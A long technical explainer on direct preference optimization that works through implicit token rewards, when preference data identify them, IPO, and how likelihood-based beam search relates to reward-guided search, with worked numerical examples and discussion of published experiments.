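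Skalse and colleagues also show that people's comparisons of fragments of every length, including single steps against nothing, would be enough to determine the reward of every possible transition. In the example, people would choose *a* alone over an empty text 50 per cent of the time if all reward comes at the end, and 67 per cent of the time if the opening *a* is worth ln 2. This works only if people judge a fragment by the reward it has already collected. Hejna and colleagues argue that people judge fragments by the outcome they are likely to lead to, in which case the choices would again determine advantages.

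The ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. Skalse and colleagues call an application tolerant of an ambiguity if every candidate reward leads to the same result. Choosing the best text is tolerant because all the candidates agree on the totals, but explaining which word a person disliked is not, because the candidates can assign different rewards to the same token. Interpreting a token's log-ratio as its hidden reward requires assuming that the soft value is the same at every prefix. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make this assumption, and that it amounts to treating the agent as myopic. The assumption fails for text whenever early words affect how good the answer can be.

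### How comparisons can determine the advantage

Suppose we know exactly how often people prefer each answer to each other answer. The Bradley-Terry formula turns those frequencies into reward differences, so we know every answer's reward up to one constant for the prompt. Adding this constant to the rewards multiplies every answer's weight and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels, so we know the optimal model's probability for every answer.

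Token probabilities can be calculated from the probabilities of whole responses. In the example, the optimal model gives aa, ab, ba and bb probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An opening a therefore has probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a second a after it has probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Dividing these by the reference probabilities and taking logarithms gives the advantages. The advantage of every token is uniquely determined, even though nobody judged individual tokens and infinitely many sets of hidden rewards are still possible.

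This argument rests on seven conditions, and each of them can fail separately.

### People choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80 per cent preference means a reward gap of 1.39 and a 99 per cent preference means a gap of 4.60. If human errors followed a normal curve instead, the same frequencies would mean gaps of 0.84 and 2.33. The larger gap is about 3.3 times the smaller one under Bradley-Terry and about 2.8 times under the normal curve, so using the wrong formula distorts the relative size of rewards as well as their scale.

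Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Oddly, the result implies that noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. If people always chose the better answer, even unlimited data would determine only the order of the answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the worse answer less often as the gap in reward widens, so the frequency of these errors determines the size of the gap.

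Pooled preferences from people with different tastes can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if each person's preferences fit it. Suppose half of the labelers give answers A, B and C rewards of 3, 0 and −3, while the other half are indifferent. Overall, A beats B with odds of about 2.7 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds. Bradley-Terry then requires odds of about 7 to 1 for A against C, but the actual odds are 3 to 1, so no single set of rewards fits all three comparisons. DPO would settle on a compromise, and the token rewards would be advantages under rewards that neither group holds.

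### Both answers start at the same prompt and run to the end

When the compared answers have different prompts or are cut short, their soft values don't cancel. In the example, people might see only the first token. If they judge by the rewards collected so far, and all reward comes at the end, they will choose a and b equally often. DPO would then learn log-ratios of zero instead of the advantages, 0.41 and −0.69. If they judge by soft value, they will choose a three times as often as b, and DPO will learn the correct probability of 0.75. The same problem arises when a training program cuts long answers off at a length limit, because people compared the full answers but the loss leaves out the endings.

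### Only the model adds text

If something else can add text, such as a user's reply or the output of a search tool, the prefix after a token is no longer certain. Cao and colleagues derive their formula for random transitions. Without discounting, and with the reference model put in, it becomes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

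The log-ratio now contains the expected soft value of the next prefix, while the next term in the sum subtracts the soft value of the prefix that actually occurred, so the two no longer cancel. Each random event leaves a difference between the actual and expected soft values, which is a measure of luck.

Suppose a model sends a query to a search tool, which returns a useful page half of the time. The final answer earns a reward of 2 if the page is useful and 0 if it isn't. In each case there is only one sensible way to finish, and the reference model already writes it almost every time. Two transcripts with the same query then have nearly equal sums of log-ratios under the optimal model, so the DPO formula predicts that people will be indifferent. But people prefer the transcript with the useful page 88 per cent of the time. Training can close this gap only by changing the probabilities of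 the words after the search result. It does this mostly by making the sensible finish after a useless page less likely, even though the model had nothing better to write there.

The proofs by Rafailov and colleagues assume deterministic transitions, so they don't cover multi-turn conversations or web-browsing agents. Rafailov and colleagues list both among the promising uses of their result, and they suggest that DPO on complete transcripts could teach an agent to explore optimally. A simple way to make transitions deterministic in conversations is to treat everything up to the user's latest message as the prompt and compare single replies.

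### The comparisons cover every answer

Full coverage doesn't require people to compare every pair of answers, because reward differences add up along a chain of comparisons. In the two-token example, three comparisons are enough if they link all four answers. When two answers differ only in the last token, comparing them can be enough to determine the advantages at that token. For example, people prefer aa to ab with odds of 2 to 1, and these are the only two continuations of a, so their probabilities must be 2/3 and 1/3. Earlier tokens require more comparisons, because the advantage of a as the first token depends on every answer that starts with a or b.

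Suppose the data contain unlimited comparisons of aa with ba and no others, and people choose aa 80 per cent of the time. The reference model is still uniform and beta is still 1. Every model in the following table predicts this rate exactly and so reaches the lowest possible DPO loss.

| How the model divides the credit | Probability of opening a | Probability of a after a | Probability of a after b | Token reward of opening a | Predicted share preferring ab to bb |
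|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first token | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 80% |
| All on the second token | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 20% |
| Blame on the first, credit on the second | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.92 | 5% |
| The true optimum of the example | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 67% |

The first two models give aa and ba the same implicit rewards, 0.47 and −0.92. Their implicit rewards differ only for answers that are missing from the data. The probability of an opening a could be anything strictly between 0 and 1, as long as the second-token probabilities compensate, so the data don't determine even the sign of its token reward.

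Training still produces one particular solution, which we can calculate if we store a separate set of logits for each prefix, start from the reference model and take very small gradient steps. The probability of *a* is then 0.71 as the first token, 0.60 after *a* and 0.37 after *b*, which gives the first *a* a token reward of 0.36 and the second 0.18. Nothing in the preferences supports this two-to-one division. It arises because a change to the first-token logits initially affects the gap between the two answers twice as much as the same change to the logits at either second position. A real network shares parameters between prefixes, so it would arrive at a different division, for equally incidental reasons or for good ones if what it learned from other prompts carries over.

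Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a way to measure such a problem. They call the set of all rewards consistent with the feedback the feasible set, and note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of it and treat it as the truth. They instead choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error over the feasible set, and report that error. Here, the worst-case error is zero for comparing aa with ba. There is no finite bound on the error for the token reward of an opening a, because the feasible values run from ln 2 down without limit.

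Gao and colleagues claim that local credits are weakly identified. This is right for training on real data, and the table shows how severe the problem can be. It arises because training uses only the totals for complete answers and the data lack nearly all possible answers. Gao and colleagues attribute it to the objective, which constrains only the totals while users query the parts, but with full coverage the totals would be enough. They propose training on prefixes. If we count a win as a correct answer, this would give the opening *a* a positive token reward in this example, because answers that start with *a* win 80 per cent of the recorded comparisons. That may be a sensible default, but it is not evidence about *ab*.

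No real dataset has full coverage. Theoretical work on DPO defines coverage somewhat differently. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), data have global coverage of a model if the model's probability for any answer is at most a fixed multiple of that answer's probability in the data. The paper proves that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to guarantee finding the best model. Reinforcement learning that generates new answers during training needs coverage only of models within a limited KL divergence of the reference, because the KL penalty keeps it in that region. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the result and explains that good answers missing from the data produce no gradient signal, and an offline method cannot explore to find them.

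This theorem concerns the quality of the final model. Correct token rewards are a stricter requirement, because two models can both write mostly good answers but assign different rewards to the same tokens.

### Preferences are not unanimous

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry gap between them is infinite. The DPO loss for such a pair is about 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.002 at a gap of 6, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. A larger beta reduces the change in log-probabilities needed for a given gap in implicit reward, but an infinite gap needs an infinite change at any beta.

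Most pairs in real preference data receive a single label, so the data look unanimous even when people disagree. The size of the token rewards then depends on when training stops and how strongly the network generalizes from one pair to others.

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in 2023 to deal with this problem. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains their reasoning: fitting a separate reward model had been an unnoticed source of restraint, and without it DPO can drift towards models that always give the same answer. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In the form given by *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), it is

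$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2\right],$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Each label pulls the gap towards one half and no further. When labels for a pair conflict, the best gap is the share of people choosing the first answer minus one half.

| Share choosing the first answer | Gap in implicit reward under DPO | Gap under IPO |
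|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no finite value | 0.50 |

IPO doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, so its token rewards have a different meaning. It maximizes the probability that the model's answer is preferred to one drawn from a comparison distribution, minus the usual KL penalty. This is the RLHF problem with a win rate in place of the reward, so the ideal log-ratios are advantages for the win rate. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the optimum therefore depends on which comparison answers the data contain. In the two-token example, the win rate of aa is higher than that of ab by 0.17 if every comparison answer is aa, and by 0.13 if every comparison answer is ba. The Bradley-Terry reward gap between aa and ab is ln 2 in both cases.

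### Beta and the reference model are known

If we have the two models but don't know beta, we can compute the token rewards only up to a common factor. This factor doesn't affect the ranking of tokens, but it matters if we want to combine token rewards with another score or measure the strength of a preference. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by $c$ at a fixed beta has the same effect on the optimal model as dividing beta by $c$. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way can therefore still produce different language models.

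Beta also affects the advantages. With the example's rewards and beta at 0.1, opening with a has an advantage of 0.07 and opening with b has one of −1.25, compared with 0.41 and −0.69 at beta 1. When beta is small, the soft value at the prompt is already close to the highest reward, so a good token gains little and a bad one loses much more. A token's advantage is therefore defined only for a given beta and reference.

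A wrong reference model distorts the token rewards more than an unknown beta does. Suppose we compare the optimal model in the example with a substitute reference that opens with the token a 90 per cent of the time. The token reward of the opening a becomes ln(0.75/0.9) = −0.18 instead of 0.41. In effect, the calculation adds a second set of token rewards for the differences between the true reference and its substitute. This is a practical risk when a developer releases a tuned model without the exact model that preference training started from.

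### The tuned model can represent the optimum, and training finds it

Because a network has a fixed number of parameters, it may be unable to represent the exact optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then selects the model whose implied rewards best fit the preferences, which may not be the model nearest the optimum. The fit weights each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. The paper shows that the resulting model can reverse the order of people's preferences, or give a lower average reward than the starting model, even with infinite data and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

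A reversal can happen in a simple model whose second-token probabilities can't depend on the first token. Suppose people prefer aa to ab with odds of 2 to 1, and bb to ba with the same odds. If 90 per cent of the comparisons are between ba and bb, the response ending in a wins only 37 per cent of all comparisons. The model fits this data best by favoring b in the second position regardless of the first token, so it ranks ab above aa, against the preferences in its training data. If the proportions of the two comparisons were swapped, it would instead wrongly rank ba above bb.

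*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) makes a related point without a formal theorem. When the available models cannot represent the true optimum, one may fit preferences well and still produce a worse policy than another that is closer to the truth, and several very different models may fit equally well. It is an open question how much this matters for large transformers, which can represent far more than the crude model above. The theory does show that more comparisons of the same kind will not always correct the token rewards.

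### What does a token reward of zero mean?

A token reward of zero means that the tuned model and the reference give the token the same probability. Under the ideal conditions, it also means that the token is exactly as good as the soft value of its prefix. Zero doesn't separate good tokens from bad ones, because the average token reward is usually not zero. When the reference model writes the text, the average reward of the next token is negative at every prefix where the models differ, just as the average is negative for whole answers. When the tuned model writes it, the average is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive. For the first token in the example, the average is −0.14 under the reference model and 0.13 under the tuned model. A rule that flags every token with a negative reward would flag more of the reference model's writing than of the tuned model's,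 partly because of which model wrote it.

A token's reward also has an upper limit but no lower one. Because no probability can exceed one, the reward is at most $\beta \log (1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s))$. Only tokens to which the reference model gives a low probability can therefore receive large positive rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token with a reference probability of 0.99 can receive at most about 0.001, however essential it is to the answer.

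The same arithmetic causes a problem for Yuan and colleagues' variant, which uses the total log-ratio to predict whether a single answer is correct. On an easy prompt, where nearly all of the reference model's answers are correct, accurate predictions would need large positive totals for nearly all of them. But the average total over those answers cannot be above zero. Paired comparisons avoid this problem because the prompt constant absorbs any shift that the answers share.

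### Why preferred answers can lose probability

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall in the probability of preferred answers during DPO to the implicit reward's negative average on the reference model's own text, since the reference model is usually fine-tuned on those same answers. Consistent with this, when Rafailov and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the average for preferred answers stayed above zero. In a robotics task trained with the related method of Hejna and colleagues, implicit rewards rose when there was no prior fine-tuning.

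The explanation is correct but incomplete, because it applies to any movement away from the reference, including a harmful one. It leaves open how far the probability should fall and which answers should gain it. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. People prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time, and nobody has compared C with either. With beta at 1, a tuned model with probabilities of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.2 fits the data perfectly, and so does one with 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95. Both have the same DPO loss, but the second is ten times less likely than the reference to write the preferred answer, A, and almost always writes C.

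*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) identifies this weakness in both DPO and IPO. Their losses control the ratio between the probabilities of two answers but not the probability of either one, so when there are too few comparisons, the optimum is not unique and the KL penalty becomes ineffective. A fall in an answer's probability can therefore reflect either the harmless arithmetic or a shift of probability to answers outside the data. Distinguishing the two requires examining what the tuned model now writes.

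One remedy is to restore the penalty by adding an explicit KL term to the DPO loss. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), described in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, does this and estimates the term on text that the model generates during training. In the three-answer example, the divergence from the reference is 0.15 for the first model and 1.35 for the second, so the extra term would strongly favor the first. It would also narrow the choice in the aa and ba example by pulling the model towards equal probabilities for ab and bb. That division of credit is closest to the reference model, but it still isn't based on any human judgement about either answer.

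## Why can searching for likely text amount to searching for reward?

In RLHF, the reward comes only with the last token, so all unfinished answers have the same total reward and beam search cannot use it to rank them.

Scoring only complete answers avoids this problem, but it can take an enormous number of attempts. Suppose the optimal model makes each token of a good 20-token answer twice as probable as the reference model does. The whole answer is then $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as probable. Sampling complete answers from the reference model, and accepting them at rates that reproduce the optimal model, may take about a million draws for each accepted answer. With the soft value of every prefix, a sampler could accept or reject one token at a time, which would take about two draws per token, or 40 for the answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues,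 2025) proves that any algorithm with only end-of-answer rewards must, in the worst case, compute a number of rewards proportional to the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the whole answer.

Earlier methods therefore trained a separate value network to score unfinished text. Commonly, the reference model writes many answers, each answer is scored, and the network learns to predict the final score from each prefix. This extra network must be trained and run, and its errors affect the search. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that an optimally tuned model's token probabilities already contain the same information.

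### From soft values to likelihood

Suppose a search has extended the prompt by $K$ tokens. A sensible score for the result adds the rewards so far, the reference model's log-probability for the new tokens (times beta) and the soft value of the prefix reached:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + V(s_{K+1}).$$

The middle term penalizes text that the reference model would rarely write. For an optimal model, we already know that each reward equals the scaled log-ratio plus $V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$. When we substitute this into the sum, the reference terms cancel and so do all the soft values except the one at the prompt:

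$$S = V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{K} \beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The paper prints $V(s_1)$ with a minus sign by mistake, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the term is the same for every continuation of a prompt. The partial answer with the highest score is therefore the one with the highest probability under the optimal model. In the two-token example, with beta at 1, the opening a scores ln 0.5 + ln 3 = 0.405, and the second formula gives the same result, ln 2 + ln 0.75 = 0.405.

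A search program can therefore rank prefixes by the tuned model's probabilities instead of using the value network. Rafailov and colleagues describe the switch to beam search as a one-line code change.

The prefix identity implies that searching for text that is likely under a DPO model is exactly a value-guided search for that model's own implicit reward. This holds even if the model is badly trained and the reward is poor.

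Rafailov and colleagues also claim that algorithms such as Monte Carlo tree search are equivalent to likelihood search on a DPO model. The derivation shows only that the two can have the same objective. They can still produce different answers, because Monte Carlo tree search updates its estimates of each branch's value as it explores and can go back to a branch it had explored little, whereas beam search never goes back to a prefix it has dropped.

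### Likelihood and log-ratio search have different targets

One could also rank prefixes by the log-ratio, $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, instead of by $\log \pi^*$. For complete answers to one prompt, the two searches look for the maximum of different quantities:

- Searching on $\log \pi^*$ maximizes $r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the reward plus a bonus for being ordinary text.
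- Searching on $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ maximizes $r(x,y)$, the reward alone.

The earlier example with two possible answers shows the difference. With beta at 1:

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | $\log \pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.52 | −0.30 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.90 | 0.70 |

Likelihood search returns A, the worse answer, because the reference model generates it four times as often as B, while log-ratio search returns B. When beta is below about 0.72, B's higher reward outweighs the difference in frequency, and both searches return B.

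Likelihood search also disadvantages answers that can be worded in many ways. If a model is equally likely to word a good answer in ten ways, each wording has only a tenth of the answer's probability, and a worse answer with a single standard wording may score higher. The log-ratio avoids this problem because the reference model's probability is divided among the wordings too.

But the reference term keeps the search close to ordinary text, where the learned reward is more likely to be reliable. Log-ratio search has no such constraint, so if training has accidentally given some strange string a high implicit reward, a thorough search will find it. Zhou and colleagues, who search on the log-ratio, limit this risk by having another language model propose the text.

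Neither search quite maximizes the RLHF objective, which penalizes a model for concentrating on a single answer. A model that always writes $y$ scores $r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and likelihood search finds the answer that makes this score highest. But sampling from the optimal model scores higher still, by $\beta \log (1/\pi^*(y \mid x))$. In the table's example, sampling scores 0.30, while always writing A scores −0.22. Search therefore makes the output worse by this objective, and is justified only if getting one good answer matters more than preserving the model's variety.

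### Beam search on Reddit summaries

Rafailov and colleagues tried likelihood search on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used the Reddit TL;DR dataset, which contains 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of forum posts. They first fine-tuned the model to write summaries, then trained it with DPO at three values of beta. For 256 held-out posts, they generated summaries with different numbers of beams (partial answers that the search keeps at each step). GPT-4 then compared each summary with the one people had preferred in the dataset, showing the two in random order.

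Searching with five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. Rafailov and colleagues call this comparable to the gains that Sidharth Mudgal and colleagues reported for search with a trained value network. But with more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so that bias cannot explain the fall.

The improvement at five beams is encouraging, but the learned reward may not have caused it. The paper's general setting was to sample at a temperature of 1, drawing each token at random from the model's unmodified probabilities. The single-beam baseline was therefore probably random sampling, and some of its errors look like unlucky draws. One single-beam summary describes a man who pushed someone for five blocks "because I had headphones in", when the poster says he noticed the man only because he wasn't wearing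 headphones. A search for likely text would avoid many such errors even on a model with no preference training. The paper doesn't report a beam search over the reference model, which would have separated this effect from the effect of DPO.

The sample is also small, at 256 posts. With win rates near 50%, each has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A gain of 10 points is probably real, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the best number of beams is four, five or six.

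The same pattern appears in a model trained by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter model that CarperAI had trained on the same dataset with PPO, an algorithm often used in RLHF, and tested it with one, two, five and seven beams. (More beams exhausted the GPU's memory.) Two beams raised the win rate and shortened the summaries, while five and seven lowered the win rate and lengthened them. This fits the theory, which applies to any method that approaches the optimum of the RLHF objective. It also suggests that the harm from wider search isn't specific to DPO.

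### Why did more search make the summaries worse?

Rafailov and colleagues interpret the longer summaries as a sign of over-optimization. A learned reward agrees with human judgement on most text but overrates some of it. A search that considers more candidates is more likely to find an overrated one, and will tend to choose it because the search picks the highest score. If one answer in a hundred has an implicit reward far above its true quality, the chance that a set of independent answers contains at least one of these is about 5% for five answers and 18% for twenty. Beams are not independent, but considering more of them still makes the search more likely to find an overrated answer.

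Length is a plausible source of such errors. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that implicit rewards had little or no correlation with length on answers like those in the training data. On answers that the tuned models wrote, however, length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward. Beam search compares answers that the model writes, so an accuracy check on held-out human comparisons could miss the problem.

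Removing the length bias may not be enough. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B both with ordinary DPO and with an added length penalty. Both versions over-optimized as training moved them away from the reference model. The researchers also found that weaker models extrapolated much more strongly from length than stronger ones. A small model such as Pythia 2.8B may therefore exaggerate the problem, but a larger model may still have other errors that a search could exploit.

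The length explanation is harder to apply to likelihood search, because the length bias is in the log-ratio, whereas beam search ranked the summaries by probability. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so likelihood search should favor short text. One of the published examples, a summary of a post about a woman who pricked her hand on a used syringe while cleaning a shop bathroom, suggests how long text can still rank highest. With five beams, the model wrote a reasonable, if wordy, summary. With twenty, it wrote a similar summary and then copied the post word for word until it reached the length limit. Copied text is easy to predict, so each copied token can have a probability near one and reduce the total very little. The reference term gives almost no protection here, because copied text is probably easy for the reference model to predict as well.

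Many beam-search programs also divide each answer's log-probability by its length before choosing one, which favors answers with long stretches of predictable text. Rafailov and colleagues don't say whether their program did this. If it did, part of the lengthening came from a scoring rule that the equivalence doesn't cover. Over-optimization of the learned reward is still a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

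### Ranking another model's answers

A search can limit over-optimization by letting a different model write the candidates. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) does this for mathematics and programming problems. The generator learns only from correct solutions. A second model, the verifier, learns by DPO from pairs of solutions to the same problem, with the correct one preferred and the incorrect one rejected. Checking the final number or running the program's tests shows which solutions are correct, so no human has to compare them.

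In each of three training rounds, the generator writes 16 solutions to every training problem. The correct ones go into the generator's next training set, and all of them go into the verifier's training data. After the last round, the generator writes many solutions to each test problem, and the verifier selects the one to which it assigns the highest probability. This is a likelihood search over complete answers, limited to those the generator wrote.

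Choosing among 64 candidates in this way improved accuracy over earlier methods of self-training and verification by 6–17 percentage points on mathematics and 4–12 on programming, with 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Code Llama. Accuracy leveled off at around 16 candidates. On grade-school mathematics, the DPO verifier's lead over majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, began to shrink slightly beyond 64 candidates.

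Hosseini and colleagues also trained a conventional verifier, which predicts whether a single solution is correct, on the same solutions. On the grade-school problems it could not make effective use of more than four candidates, and on programming it fell behind the DPO verifier when there were more than 16. Fine-tuning updated only a small set of added parameters in both verifiers, so the comparison may not hold when all parameters are trained.

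When the verifier wrote solutions itself, its accuracy began to fall after a small number of training updates, even though it became substantially more useful as a ranker over the first 2,000. This can happen when, as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C, DPO moves most of the probability to C, which is missing from the data. A ranker that only compares A with B still ranks them correctly, but a search over everything the model might write would find C.

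Rafailov and colleagues suggest that V-STaR's separate generator helps prevent this kind of exploitation. The verifier became worse at writing solutions, which supports their suggestion, but neither group reports directly comparing beam search on the verifier with ranking the generator's solutions. A separate generator also limits the verifier, which cannot choose a good answer that the generator never writes.

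### A good prefix may not lead to the best answer

So far the failures have come from imperfect rewards. Search can also fail when the rewards and soft values are exact, because a soft value averages over all the ways to continue a prefix.

Greedy search, which keeps only the best prefix at each step, can miss the answer with the highest reward. In a new two-token example with a uniform reference model and beta at 1, suppose the exponentials of the rewards for aa, ab, ba and bb are 3, 3, 5 and 0.2. After an opening a, the average is 3, so the soft value is ln 3, or 1.10. After b, the average is (5 + 0.2)/2 = 2.6, so the soft value is ln 2.6, or 0.96. Greedy search therefore chooses a and ends with a reward of 1.10, missing ba, which has a reward of 1.61.

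The optimal model chooses opening a with probability 0.54, so likelihood search makes the same mistake, as the equivalence implies. A beam of two avoids it by keeping both openings. Lowering beta while keeping the rewards fixed also works, because the soft value of b then gives more weight to its best continuation. Greedy search chooses b once beta drops below about 0.75.

For a model that is optimal for some reward, ranking prefixes by probability gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of reward so far, reference term and soft value. Any procedure that depends only on this order will therefore return the same answer with either score. A procedure that discards the best answer even with perfect soft values will also discard it with perfect probabilities. Comparing every complete answer would find the one with the highest score, but that score includes the reference term as well as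 the reward, and a real prompt has too many possible answers to compare.

### When beam search needs an enormous beam

A beam of two was enough in the small example, but Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where the necessary width grows exponentially with the length of the answer. There are two possible tokens, 0 and 1, the reference model is uniform, and answers have $H$ tokens, where $H$ is even. Rewards follow three rules:

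- An answer that opens with 1 has a reward of ½, whatever comes next.
- An answer that opens with 0 has a reward of 1 if all the tokens in its second half are 0.
- Any other answer that opens with 0 has a reward of 0.

Opening with 1 guarantees a reward of ½, while opening with 0 does better only if the second half is perfect. Rohatgi and colleagues set beta to $1/((H-2)\ln 2)$, which is about 0.08 for 20 tokens. This gives an opening 1 a soft value of 0.50 and an opening 0 a soft value of 0.44. These values stay the same throughout the first half of the answer, so every prefix that opens with 1 ranks above every prefix that opens with 0 until the halfway point. By then, there are $2^{9} = 512$ prefixes that open with 1, so a beam of 512 or fewer will have discarded all the others and will end with a reward of ½. To avoid this with 100 tokens, the beam would have to keep more than $2^{49}$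 prefixes, or about 560 trillion.

The reference model is uniform, so probability and log-ratio rank prefixes of equal length in the same order, and switching from one to the other doesn't improve the search.

Drawing answers at random from the optimal model can find an answer with a reward of 1, because it sometimes follows the less promising opening, which beam search never does. About a third of the draws have a reward of 1 and nearly all the rest have ½, so the average is about ⅔. If we draw ten answers and keep the best, the chance of getting a reward of 1 is about 98%.

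In a related construction, Rohatgi and colleagues weight the reference model's probabilities by the reward itself rather than by its exponential. With 20 tokens, beam search of width 512 or less gets a reward of about 0.002, while random draws average at least a third.

These are worst cases, designed to defeat beam search, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search beats sampling on other problems. Even greedy search would find the best answer in the constructed cases if each prefix were scored by the reward of its *best* continuation. Soft values approach that score as beta goes to zero, but beta has to be very small for long answers. Methods tend to use the average over continuations because it is much easier to learn from sampled text. How often real writing resembles the constructed cases is an open question, but a mathematics problem might do so if a routine first step usually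 leads to a partial solution and an unusual one occasionally leads to a complete proof.

### Sampling with backtracking

With exact soft values, sampling from the optimal model only requires multiplying the reference model's probability for each token by $e^{V(s')/\beta}$, where $s'$ is the resulting prefix, and drawing a token in proportion to the product. With estimated values, small errors can accumulate. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the correct method writes the letters a and b equally often. If the value estimates are 10% too high after every a, the sampler writes a about 52.4% of the time. This is hard to notice in ten letters, but in a thousand the expected number of a's rises from 500 to 524, a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations.

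The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, called VGB, allows the sampler to delete tokens as well as add them. Write $W(s)$ for the estimate of $e^{V(s)/\beta}$. At each step, the algorithm stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it moves to a neighboring prefix, with these weights:

$$\text{add token } a:\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,W(s'), \qquad \text{delete the last token}:\ W(s).$$

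At the prompt the sampler can only add a token, and at the end of an answer it can only delete one. In the example with exponentials 3, 3, 5 and 0.2, the exact $W$ after an opening *a* is 3. Deleting has weight 3 and the two possible additions have weight 1.5 each, so the sampler is equally likely to move back or forward. If the estimate is wrongly 6, the sampler will choose *a* from the prompt too often, 70% of the time instead of 54%. But the same overestimate gives deleting *a* weight 6, against a total of 3 for the additions, so two thirds of the sampler's moves from *a* take it back to the prompt.

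The correction is exact. In the long run, the sampler crosses the link between a prefix $s$ and its parent at a rate proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,W(s)$ in each direction, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the reference model's probability for the whole prefix. A complete answer has only one link, so if $W$ there is the true $e^{r/\beta}$, the sampler reaches the answer at a rate proportional to its probability under the optimal model. Errors in $W$ at unfinished prefixes change how long the sampler takes to reach a complete answer, but not which answers it favors in the long run.

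Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the estimates are within a constant factor of the true values and the final rewards are exact, the sampler's distribution comes close to the optimal one after roughly $H^2$ steps. The sampler may stop partway through an answer and have to be rerun, which raises the total to roughly $H^3$ steps. Ordinary generation takes $H$ steps, so for a 1,000-token answer the theoretical method needs far more computation. In their experiments, they stopped at the first complete answer, which takes less computation but can bias the result.

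Their experiments used small models and rewards of 0 or 1. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, had to write sentences without the letter e, GPT-4o-mini judged the backtracking sampler's sentences more coherent than those of a sampler that only added tokens. When the same model wrote test cases for a Python function, backtracking matched the correct distribution of lengths more closely, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but made no clear difference to the types of data in the tests or the number of distinct tests. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements mostly came with extra computation.

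Backtracking would achieve nothing for a DPO model used alone. The model's implicit value for a prefix corresponds to $W(s) = \pi(s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$. Multiplying this by the reference model's probability gives back the tuned model's probability, so guided sampling with implicit values is the same as ordinary generation from the tuned model. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that such values avoid the accumulation of errors over long answers because they are consistent from one prefix to the next. But backtracking over the tuned model's own scores cannot correct a wrong ranking of complete answers. It becomes useful when a more reliable test of the finished answer is available, such as running a program. The implicit values then only have to steer the sampler towards promising text, and the test determines which finished answers the sampler is more likely to return.

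## How can small models guide the search of a larger one?

V-STaR used one model to write answers and another to rank them. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues applied the same approach to unfinished text, using ranking models much smaller than the one generating the text. In their method, weak-to-strong search, a large language model proposes continuations, and a small tuned model and its untuned version are used to score each one by the log-ratio of the probabilities they assign to it. The large model needs no retraining, so tuning a model with 124 million parameters can be enough to steer one with 8 billion.

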